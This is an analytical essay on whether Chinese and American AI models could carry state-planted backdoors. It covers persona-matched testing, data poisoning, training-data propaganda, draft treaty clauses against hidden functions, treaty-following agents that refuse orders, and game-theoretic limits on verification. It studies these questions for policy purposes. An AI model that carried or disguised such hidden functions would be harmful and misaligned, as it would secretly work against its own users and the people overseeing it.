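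An official Chinese notice about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was more specific, but it concerned the program around the model, not the model's weights. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, sends files and commands to a Claude model on a remote server, and carries out the instructions it returns. Because the program is ordinary code, an engineer could read it or watch its traffic to check whether it treated Chinese users differently, and Anthropic could remove any code that did so in an update. So even a serious fault in Claude Code wouldn't show that Anthropic had trained Claude to work against China.

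China would also have a hard time testing American models the way Americans have tested Chinese ones. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, and neither its products nor OpenAI's are lawfully available in mainland China. Chinese researchers therefore can't download the models behind those products, alter them and test them again, as Hirundo did with Qwen3-Coder. They could only query the models through a service that the company can change at any time. We can therefore infer less from the lack of Chinese evidence against American models than from the lack of American evidence against Qwen.

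American agencies have suggested that providers quietly alter their answers to confirmed distillers, which gives Beijing one documented reason for suspicion. Particular Chinese users would then get worse answers, with the US government's encouragement. A provider could do this with a filter on its server, without changing the model.

Some Chinese commentators worry more about losing access. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) reprints a note by the editors of a Chinese journal, who argue that the United States can use the world's dependence on its software as a weapon. They cite the restriction of some American software and information services in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. The restrictions were public, and a government that can cut a rival off from a hosted model doesn't need a backdoor to deny it access.

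### Telling design from a by-product

In all of these cases the model did something its users wouldn't want, and the question is whether somebody had planned it.

Matched personas are the first thing to get right. The tester changes one fact about the customer, such as its country, and keeps the type of organisation, the task and the security requirements the same. Hirundo's gap was

70% (US contractor) − 59% (Chinese contractor) = 11 points

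This is better than comparing a prompt that names an agency with one that names no customer, but it still leaves two possibilities. If a Brazilian contractor's apps are also vulnerable 70% of the time, Qwen3-Coder writes safer code for Chinese customers and does not treat Americans worse than other foreigners. If the Brazilian figure is 59%, the model writes less secure code for Americans in particular. Running the same prompts on American and European models would show how large such gaps are in models that nobody suspects of sabotage.

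Even if a model treats only Americans worse, the cause could be ordinary training data. Chinese websites contain plenty of hostile text about the American military, and a model could learn a bad association from it, much as CrowdStrike suggests DeepSeek-R1 did with Falun Gong. Tests with matched personas can therefore show which users a model treats worse, but they usually can't show the reason.

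Testers also need many runs, because a model gives different answers to the same prompt. With 100 apps for each contractor, the difference between 70% and 59% would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the 11-point gap might be due to chance. With 1,000 apps each, the margin falls to about 4 points and the gap is almost certainly real. Testing many phrases makes false positives more likely. At the usual 5% threshold, one comparison in twenty looks significant by chance, so a researcher who tests Booz Allen's 27 phrases should expect one or two false positives unless the analysis corrects for the number of comparisons.

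Testing a model in several languages helps because different aims would leave different patterns. Training for Chinese regulators should have its strongest effect in Chinese, as it did in Kimi K2 Thinking, while sabotage of American software would have to work in English. Booz Allen also ran its prompts in Mandarin, but its published findings cover only the English prompts. If Qwen3-Coder's American gap turned out to be larger in Mandarin than in English, that would count against the view that the gap was aimed at American programmers.

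The flaws in CrowdStrike's Tibetan example look much more like bad programming than deliberate sabotage. DeepSeek-R1 wrote passwords straight into the program, where any attacker might find them, and some of the code wasn't valid PHP, the programming language it was supposed to be in. A saboteur would want a program that works, so that the victim installs it, and ideally a weakness that only the saboteur knows how to use. It would be far more suspicious if one unusual flaw appeared repeatedly, and only for American government customers.

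A clever designer could make deliberate flaws look careless. A planted tendency to make slightly more ordinary mistakes would give no one secret access, but it would be easy to deny and might still be useful if the model had enough users. Testing a model's outputs can therefore make deliberate design look less likely, but can't rule it out.

Training records could come closer to showing whether the gap was deliberate. It almost certainly was if Alibaba trained the model on examples with flawed code for American customers and sound code for Chinese ones, or used a grader that rewarded flaws when the customer was American. Earlier versions of the model could also show when the gap appeared. If it appeared just after the stage that taught the party's views, and the training data for that stage contained no code, it was almost certainly a by-product. The public doesn't have such records for Qwen3-Coder,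 and American companies don't publish theirs either. Colville adds that many Chinese developers withhold the details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies.

Even if a company were proven to have done it on purpose, the state might not have ordered it. An engineer might have acted alone, or a manager might have hoped to please officials who had never asked for it. No public evidence shows a state-ordered backdoor in a Chinese or American language model. Governments may know more than they publish. The House Committee on Homeland Security, for example, attached a classified annex to its November 2026 report.

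If the by-product explanation is right, the Chinese government still bears some responsibility, because it told companies to train models on its political values. The weaker code for Uyghurs, and perhaps for American contractors, would then be a side effect that the government may not have known about.

### The ban on DeepSeek

In October 2026, without waiting for proof, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. The Indian Express reports that the department also banned them from acquiring DeepSeek products or other companies' services developed using DeepSeek. The Pentagon and some other agencies had already barred Chinese models.

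Avoiding DeepSeek can be sensible even if a backdoor is unlikely. An agency that can buy a similar American model gives up little, so a small chance of serious harm may be reason enough. DeepSeek's weak resistance to hijacking is a good reason not to let it handle government email, regardless of what anyone in Beijing intended. When people use DeepSeek's own app, their text also goes to the company's servers, which is a risk unrelated to the weights.

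But the ban doesn't follow the test results very closely. In Booz Allen's trials, DeepSeek V4-Pro's score rose by 5% for an American agency and Qwen3-Coder's by 130%, yet the order names DeepSeek. The order also covers services developed using DeepSeek, which seems to include a distilled model like CTGT's, even though CTGT found that its version had lost the censorship. Cohere has asked governments to say whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models run on their own computers.

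## What international law forbids and how a ban could be worded

No treaty in force deals with the aims a state trains into an AI model, and the general rules that come closest mostly cover the damage a state does rather than the tools it prepares. Suppose someone proved that Beijing had ordered Alibaba to weaken the code that Qwen3-Coder writes for American contractors. The United States could impose sanctions or ban the model, as it has banned DeepSeek from its civilian agencies, but its lawyers would struggle to name a treaty that China had broken.

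In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held that the only rules that limit a sovereign state's armaments are those the state has accepted. A model trained to sink a rival's ships is presumably an armament, so a state may build one unless it has accepted a rule against it.

### Force, coercion and spying

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. The *Tallinn Manual*, the unofficial study that classed Stuxnet as a use of force, counts a cyber operation as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack that would count. If a backdoor in a model that ran a power station caused an explosion, the state that planted it would probably have used force. But the backdoor would have harmed nobody until then, and most hidden functions would never do that kind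 of damage. Weaker code in a contractor's app, for example, usually leads to stolen data. The ban on threats doesn't help much either, because a state that conceals a backdoor isn't threatening anyone with it.

The rule of non-intervention covers some conduct that falls short of a use of force. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ found that the United States had used force by arming and training the contra rebels. Funding them was not a use of force, but it was an unlawful intervention. The court said an intervention is unlawful if a state uses coercion over matters another state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy.

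Governments disagree about what coercion means. The Dutch government wrote in 2019 that it means compelling a state to do something it would not otherwise do voluntarily. Suella Braverman, then Britain's attorney general, argued in 2022 for a wider test, under which a state is coerced if it loses its freedom of control over a matter it is entitled to decide for itself. A backdoor that shut a country's ports until it changed its foreign policy would be coercive under either test. A model that quietly gave a ministry's analysts bad advice is a harder case. The analysts would feel no pressure and would think they were deciding freely, so the bad advice might meet Braverman's test but seems not to meet the Dutch one.

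No treaty bans peacetime espionage in general, and most large states practise it. The second edition of the *Tallinn Manual* (2017) concluded that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the method may break some other rule. In 2014, after Australian agents seized papers from a lawyer acting for East Timor in a dispute with Australia, the ICJ ordered Australia not to interfere with East Timor's communications with its lawyers. The order was meant to protect East Timor's legal case and laid down no rule against spying.

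Some governments, including France, think that breaking into another state's computers violates its sovereignty even without force or coercion. Britain denies that any such separate rule exists. Even the French view is hard to apply to a tampered model, because the ministry that runs the model may have downloaded and installed it itself, without any foreign break-in.

The closest thing to a rule on the subject isn't binding. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Israel, agreed on voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace, including one that states should seek to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions" in information technology. In 2020 China proposed a data security initiative under which companies would not install backdoors to take users' data or control their systems. The United States and China have therefore both endorsed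 a version of the principle, but neither has accepted it as a legal duty.

### Weapons reviews and the European convention

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) applies while a weapon is still in development. A party that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For a targeting model, the reviewers would ask whether it can tell soldiers from civilians. They would have no reason to object to its makers having a particular enemy in mind, since armies buy most weapons with one in mind.

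Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but its armed forces review new weapons under their own rules. Retraining a model can also make an earlier review out of date. It is also doubtful that a coding model with a backdoor counts as a weapon if the state wants it only for spying.

The Biden administration launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023 that comes closer to covering training records. According to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student report commissioned by the UN's disarmament research institute, the declaration calls on states to use data sources and methods that their own defence personnel can audit. That might help a military check the systems it buys, but the declaration gives rival states no access and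 isn't binding. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on responsible military AI signed a further declaration, but the United States and China declined.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, was the first international AI treaty drafted to be legally binding. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and countries outside Europe can join. But Article 3 excludes nearly everything relevant here. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that it respects international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence, or most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, such as models in training. An intelligence agency that planted a hidden function could claim the security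 exemption. Because that exemption requires respect for international law, the agency's claim would then depend on the general rules on force, intervention and spying.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines these weapons as systems that select and attack targets based on sensor processing instead of human input. The convention has 128 parties and five protocols, none of them on autonomous weapons, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). On 4 September 2026 an expert group adopted a final report by consensus. The report set out elements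 for a possible agreement but left open whether that agreement would be legally binding.

Campaigners wanted the review conference in November, the first in five years, to give negotiators one year to write a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the conference instead agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Because the convention works by consensus, a few governments can block a text that most others support.

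Even the protocol the campaigners wanted would have done little about aims trained into a model, because it would have regulated how much control people keep over an attack. A navy could have trained a model on nothing but one rival's warships, as long as an officer made the decision to fire. A coding model that weakens a rival's software doesn't select or attack targets in the protocol's sense, so the protocol wouldn't have covered it. The talks still matter for openly national weapons, since limits on how an army may use a model would affect what the army trains it to do.

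### What the United States and China have agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' official statements. The commitments are the same, and the main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that they had already held a first session by the time China's commerce ministry announced the arrangement.

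Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. If an American agency came across something like the Alibaba model's attempted upload, it could still use the channel to ask Beijing for an explanation before accusing anyone. Beijing wouldn't have to answer truthfully, or at all, and the published terms don't oblige it to hand over training records.

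Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would come closest to addressing the verification problem, because each side might learn to look for hidden behaviour in the same way. But a government that wanted to plant a backdoor would also learn which tests the backdoor had to pass. Both countries might therefore share their methods for finding accidental faults but withhold their best methods for detecting each other's backdoors.

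Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second rule is narrower. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first rule but probably not the second.

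No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. International law can bind a state to a spoken promise. In 1933 the ICJ's predecessor held Norway to an oral assurance that its foreign minister had given Denmark about Greenland. But the judges had a written record of the minister's words, whereas the public has only one side's televised description of this conversation.

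Neither the United States nor China has announced any limit on what it may train into a model, and such a limit doesn't look close. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two countries also left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists UN reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and international courts as topics of a later joint statement by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders, but does not list AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year in mid-December.

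### Three draft clauses

If governments wanted a ban, they would have to decide what it should forbid. The clauses below are invented for illustration, and each is meant to forbid a different kind of conduct.

1. **Training clause:** No party shall train an AI model, or have one trained, to advance its strategy against another party.
2. **Export clause:** No party shall place a harmful hidden function in an AI model supplied to users in another party's territory, or have a company do so.
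3. **Tampering clause:** No party shall alter the weights, training data or training software of a model that another party or its companies are building, or have anyone else do so.

Cases from earlier sections show how differently they work:

| Conduct | Training clause | Export clause | Tampering clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A navy trains a model to recognise one rival's warships** | Breach | No breach | No breach |
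| **A state has a company train a coding model to write weaker code for a rival's ministries** | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| **A model writes weaker code for a rival's users as a by-product of political training** | Probably no breach | Depends on whether the clause requires intent | No breach |
| **A chatbot gives everyone the official line on Uyghur camps** | Depends on what "strategy" means | Probably no breach, since published rules require it | No breach |
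| **Operatives put poisoned code in public repositories that a rival's developers use** | Arguable, since the rival does the training | No breach | Breach |
| **At a government's request, a provider gives altered answers to a rival's companies that distil its model** | Arguable | Depends on whether "model" includes the service around it | Breach as worded |
| **Spies copy a rival's weights** | No breach | No breach | No breach |

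### Banning training against another party

Any country with a modern army would breach the training clause almost at once. Grantland and colleagues report that Chinese military engineers have been training an AI to coordinate drone swarms, that the Pentagon wants AI to help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and that by 2025 Russia was collecting video, telemetry and strike results from the battlefield on a large scale. The Russian data comes from fighting Ukraine, so a model trained on it would be trained against Ukraine. Ukrainian vision systems that recognise Russian vehicles would also breach the clause, and few people would want a treaty that stopped a country under attack from building them.

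An exception for self-defence would cover the Ukrainians, but also nearly everyone else, because defence ministries generally describe their plans as defensive. A model that recognises an invader's tanks will also recognise a neighbour's tanks when its own government is the invader.

The drafters could narrow the clause to forbid only a reward with a positive β, one that counts a named party's loss as a gain. That would still allow image classifiers, but it wouldn't do much about combat models, which learn the same tactics in a pure contest with or without a positive β. A navy that had been awarding its model a point for each enemy ship sunk could instead award a point for each hour its own convoy survived. The new reward would comply with the treaty, but the model would still learn to sink enemy ships if that were the best way to protect the convoy.

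Removing the rival's name would be just as easy. The US Army already trains its soldiers against invented countries, such as Donovia and Olvana, which look much like Russia and China. A simulator could likewise use an invented air force whose fighters match a real one's.

A breach of the broad clause would leave plenty of evidence, including contracts, photographs of ships and simulated battles. But lawful defence work produces the same evidence, so an inspector would learn very little from finding it. The evidence of a breach of the narrow clause would be a few lines of reward code on the accused state's own computers.

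A ban on particular targets would be more practical. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A treaty could go further and forbid training a model to disable another party's nuclear command systems. Ordinary planners could accept this, and an inspector would know to look for a simulated copy of such a system. But a state might simulate attacks on its own command system to protect it. The treaty would have to allow that, perhaps on condition that the simulation didn't reproduce another party's network.

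### Banning hidden functions in exports

The export clause fits ordinary defence planning much better. An army can prepare for war without selling tampered models, so the clause would mainly constrain an intelligence agency that wanted to repeat something like Crypto AG. Some arms exporters would also have to change their practice. A country that sells armed drones may want them to refuse to fire on its own forces, and under this clause it would have to tell the buyer about the restriction or leave it out.

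A ban on "harmful hidden functions" would need to define them carefully. No developer can list everything a model might do, so a ban on all undisclosed behaviour would make every model illegal. Companies also keep some behaviour secret for good reasons, such as how a model recognises attempts to misuse it. A workable definition might be a disposition that somebody deliberately trained into the model, that the supplier has not disclosed, and that works against the user for a state's benefit. This would cover both a simple backdoor and a model that chose its own ways of helping that state.

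The word "deliberately" protects honest developers but makes a breach hard to prove. The American appeal judges in the Anthropic case disagreed on almost the same point. A treaty could spare the complaining state from having to prove intent by adding a duty to repair. If a party showed, with an agreed test, that a model treated that party's users worse, the supplier's government would have to get the fault corrected within, say, 90 days, whatever its cause.

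Suppose the treaty set the limit at a five-point difference in the share of vulnerable programs. If testers had found Qwen3-Coder's 11-point gap with 1,000 programs for each contractor, the true gap would probably be at least 7 points, so Alibaba would have to act. With only 100 for each, the gap might be due to chance, and the complaint would fail. Hirundo's own account of its experiment suggests that a repair is possible. But the repair wouldn't reach people who had already downloaded the old weights, and a state that had planted a flaw deliberately could benefit from it until caught and then withdraw it.

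The clause also has to connect the company's conduct to the state. Under the general law of state responsibility, a government normally answers for a private company's conduct only if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct. If an official only hinted at what he wanted, there might be too little proof of this. The drafters could add the words "or knowingly allow", based on the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. The accuser would still have to show what the government knew.

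If the model was open-weight, the best physical evidence of a breach would be its weights, which would be public. Evidence of intent would be in the supplier's training records and any orders the government gave. The company running a hosted model could alter the weights after the first complaint, so the treaty would need to require it to preserve each released version.

There is likely to be a dispute over whether the clause should cover only a model's weights or also the service around it. If it covered only the weights, a government could do much the same harm to users through a filter or a standing instruction that nobody outside the company can see. But a clause that also covered the service might forbid American providers to give altered answers to distillers, who use a model's answers to train their own.

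### Banning tampering with a rival's models

The tampering clause leaves every state free to train its own models however it likes, so it restricts defence planning only when a state plans to corrupt someone else's models. Militaries would still want an exception for war. The laws of war allow ruses, including misinformation, and an army that could make enemy drones misidentify their targets would be reluctant to give up that ability in wartime.

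The theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction gives states another reason to refuse a ban on sabotage, because the ban would remove the deterrent the theory relies on. As worded, the clause would forbid a state from corrupting a rival's training data to slow its project, but not from cutting the power to its data centre. The drafters could close that gap by adding "or disrupt its training", but a government that counted on being able to stop a rival's project would then have no reason to sign.

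The words "training data" are also a problem, because developers train on the public internet, where anybody can write. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that a Moscow-based network called Pravda had published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more for AI systems than for human readers. It found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, found false claims in only 5% of chatbots' answers and suggested that chatbots cite the network mainly when better sources are scarce. Even if NewsGuard's figure is nearer the truth, it isn't obvious that publishing propaganda should count as tampering with a model, since that would put most foreign ministries' websites under suspicion.

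A ban could cover only data engineered to corrupt training, such as code samples with a hidden flaw and a trigger. It would apply to the operatives in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario but not to propaganda. Altered answers to distillers would still be a problem, because an American provider would be deliberately feeding bad data to a Chinese developer. Washington would want an exception for data that a developer took without permission. Beijing denies that its companies took any, so it would probably see the exception as a licence to sabotage them.

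After a breach, the victim would have most of the evidence, including its server logs, stored data and older copies of the weights, and could compare them to see what had changed. Showing who had done it would be much harder, as it was for Juniper. The victim may also be unable to tell whether the intruder came to change the training data or only to copy it. A ban on breaking in for any purpose would solve that problem, but it would also ban a common form of espionage, which governments have so far been unwilling to do.

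The export clause with a duty to repair looks the most useful of the three. It covers the conduct that worries people most without restricting armies. The United States and China have both already endorsed the idea behind it, though that doesn't mean they would obey it.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose that states agree on a treaty and then use AI agents built to refuse any action that would breach it, even if their own government orders it. The proposal extends an earlier one for "law-following AI", agents that would refuse to break domestic law.

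Suppose two countries adopted the export clause, and an official in one told an agent to prepare thousands of flawed code samples for a model that a company would sell to the other. The agent would compare the task with the treaty, conclude that it was helping to plant a hidden function, and decline. The official could order human engineers to do the work instead, but they are slower and may reveal it. If states depend on agents for most of the work of building models, such refusals would be an obstacle.

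The main objection is that somebody has to decide what the treaty means. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a treaty to be read in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its words in context and in light of its purpose. Honest lawyers can follow that rule and still disagree. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States to develop and test space-based defences that used new technology such as lasers. Several of the treaty's American negotiators disagreed, and in 1993 the Clinton administration returned to the stricter reading. An agent asked to plan such a test would have been working from the same text under either reading.

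If the agent has to accept its own government's interpretation of the treaty, the government can order a convenient one and the refusal is worth little. If the agent interprets the treaty for itself, its reading depends on its training, which its own country controls. A state could train an agent to read the treaty leniently whenever the state's interests were at stake, which would be another hidden disposition of the kind the treaty was supposed to prevent. A joint panel could decide instead, but it would have to rule quickly enough to be useful, and each side would have to accept rulings that restrained its own armed forces.

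Even an agent with an agreed interpretation would need a rule for doubtful cases. Suppose it estimates a 40% chance that an order would breach the treaty. It would refuse the order, along with a good deal of lawful work, if its threshold for refusing were 10%, but would carry the order out if the threshold were 90%. Each country could choose its own threshold and claim that its agents followed the treaty.

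The agent would also depend on its government for the facts. An official could say that flawed code samples were for teaching programmers about security, which is a real use for them. He could also divide the job among several agents so that none of them saw the whole plan. The Vienna Convention allows a country to suspend a treaty after a serious breach by the other side, so an official could tell the agent that the other side had broken the treaty first. The agent would then have to investigate the claim itself or trust the official.

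Armed forces might not accept AI agents that follow treaties. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly because it feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, and a treaty-following agent would be designed to refuse orders that violated a treaty. Defenders of such agents could reply that the Pentagon asks only for "any lawful use" and that the US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land. But in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that some treaties bind the United States internationally without being enforceable in its own courts until Congress passes a law. An agent would have to distinguish these treaties from ones that US courts can already enforce, and the Pentagon's lawyers would probably want to decide which were which.

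## When governments keep arms control promises

No court or police force can make a government keep a treaty. A government may still keep one because the other side would stop cooperating if it cheated. Game theory gives a fairly exact condition for when that is reason enough to comply, and we can look at real treaties to see whether governments behave that way.

### When complying pays

Suppose two states repeatedly choose whether to comply with a treaty or cheat. In each round, a state gets R if both comply, T if it cheats while the other complies, and P once the treaty has collapsed, where T is greater than R and R is greater than P. Each state weights the next round by δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, relative to the current one. If a state cheats, the other discovers it by the end of the round with probability p.

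By cheating once, a state gains T − R. If the other side finds out, the treaty collapses and the cheat loses R − P in every later round. Seen from today, that loss adds up to

δ(R − P) + δ²(R − P) + δ³(R − P) + … = δ(R − P) / (1 − δ)

The cheat suffers this loss only with probability p. So complying pays if p times the loss is at least T − R, which gives

p ≥ (T − R)(1 − δ) / (δ(R − P))

The threshold is the same for a state that plans to cheat in every round until the other side notices, since it takes the same gamble each time. With R = 3 and P = 1, the numbers come out like this:

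| T | δ | Gain from cheating once | Loss if the treaty collapses | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 0.9 | 2 | 18 | 0.11 |
| **5** | 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| **50** | 0.9 | 47 | 18 | 2.6, so none is enough |

In the first case, inspectors can miss eight out of nine violations and still deter the state from cheating, because it has so much to lose. A state that cares less about the future needs much closer watching. In the last case, the state would cheat even if it were certain to be caught, because one round of cheating is worth more to it than all the cooperation it would lose.

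More patience can help even there. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) proves that when detection is certain, enough patience always makes compliance rational. Setting p = 1 in the formula gives δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), or about 0.96 when T is 50.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats a government as one person with fixed payoffs. It also assumes that the victim can still respond when it discovers cheating and always does so by ending the treaty permanently, that evidence of cheating disappears after one round, and that nobody is wrongly accused. Some of these assumptions matter a lot for AI.

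False alarms make promises harder to keep, because a state that may lose the treaty anyway has less reason to behave. If f is the chance per round that an innocent state is taken for a cheat, the condition becomes

p ≥ f + (T − R)(1 − δ + δf) / (δ(R − P))

With a false alarm rate f of 5%, the threshold in the first case rises from 0.11 to 0.21, and the treaty lasts only 20 rounds on average even if both sides are honest. *Test-then-Punish* (2026), which studies players who use statistical tests to catch each other, derives a limit on how much an honest player can lose to false alarms. The limit rises with the false alarm rate and with patience, since patient players put more value on the future rounds they could lose. AI models often misbehave by accident, so a treaty that collapsed at the first suspicious result wouldn't last long. To last, a treaty would need some way for one side to ask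 the other for an explanation first.

A treaty is more likely to hold if evidence of cheating lasts. Suppose a state plants a hidden function that is useful for only one round, but copies of the model stay in circulation and testers keep looking. A 1.2% chance of discovery per round would then be enough to deter the state, compared with 11% if the evidence vanished. If the function stayed useful for longer, the chance needed would be somewhere between the two. This applies much more to open-weight models than to hosted ones, which their owners can delete.

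The assumption that the victim can still respond is the most doubtful one when the stakes are high. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement between two rivals to pause the development of advanced AI. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly pushes ahead and succeeds, and 1 if both race. A country caught in time gets only the racing payoff, so deterrence requires a detection chance of

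(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1) = 0.32

But the rival has to detect the cheating before the cheat catches up, which takes less time as computing power grows during the pause. In Gan's example, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause and only 5.7 months two years later. Inspectors would therefore have to work faster, which costs more, and after about 19 months deterrence would cost more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement last nearly 32 months, while doubling it would make the agreement fail from the start. Between two equally advanced countries, no finite amount of monitoring is enough if any lead is decisive. Gan says the payoffs are illustrative, so these figures aren't forecasts.

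Inspection can also make cheating less rewarding. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper about chips that could help enforce rules on their own use, argues that verification makes an agreement more stable because a cheater struggles to build a large lead. In the formula, early detection lowers T as well as raising p. The paper concedes that this fails if a state can do something decisive before anyone reacts, though nearly instant checks might leave that state only hours to act.

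The gain from cheating, T, is usually closer to 5 than to 50 for a hidden function in a coding model. The function might let a state steal a rival's data for years, but the rival could still retaliate. A backdoor in the rival's nuclear command system might prevent retaliation, and I wouldn't expect fear of losing a treaty to deter a state that thought it could win a war that way.

### Soviet germ weapons

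The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but it does not provide for inspectors. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while massively expanding its own programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Much of the work went on in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the historian Milton Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research and production facilities across the whole programme. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* gives Biopreparat alone 52 facilities and 50,000 staff,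 so the exact size is uncertain.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected the truth but got firm evidence only ten years later, when a Biopreparat director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. In May 1990 the American and British governments privately confronted Moscow. The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, told the official who brought him the draft reply that "none of what is written here is true," according to slides by CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland. President Boris Yeltsin told Western leaders about the biological weapons programme in 1992 and issued a decree banning it. Today the Russian government denies having such weapons or doing illegal work on them, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, but the United States doesn't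 believe the denial.

We know less about why Soviet leaders did it. According to a National Defense University paper, most of the information comes from former Biopreparat staff, whose clearances were too low for them to learn how the leadership made its decisions. One theory is that American disinformation had convinced Moscow that the United States was secretly keeping its own germ weapons. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the disinformation had not affected the decision.

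Whatever the motive, the formula suggests that the convention gave Moscow little reason to stop. Detection was slow, and Moscow had little to lose if it was caught. The United States had given up germ weapons on its own in 1969 and wasn't going to resume making them if the Soviet Union was caught cheating. If the collapse of a treaty would only lower a state's payoff from 3 to 2.9, the total loss in the first case is 0.9, which is less than the gain of 2 from cheating, so even certain detection wouldn't deter the state.

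This is the closest precedent for a bare ban on hidden functions in AI models, and it is discouraging. The Soviet programme needed tens of thousands of people, and one of them eventually talked. A few dozen engineers might be enough to build an aim into a model, so a defector would be less likely.

### Chemical weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, states declare their stocks of chemical weapons, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that they destroy them. The United States destroyed the last of its declared weapons in July 2023. By then the inspectors had verified the destruction of everything that parties had declared, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States finished 11 years after the final deadline and Russia five years after it. Other parties mostly accepted that the work was slow and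 dangerous and didn't treat the delays as cheating.

States have broken the Chemical Weapons Convention with weapons they didn't declare. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and chlorine again in 2018. In 2021 the other parties suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in September 2017. Six months later, somebody poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

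The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another party's territory, but by 2024 none had done so. Governments apparently preferred to accuse each other in public, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would have embarrassed the accuser. A similar right to inspect AI laboratories might also go unused.

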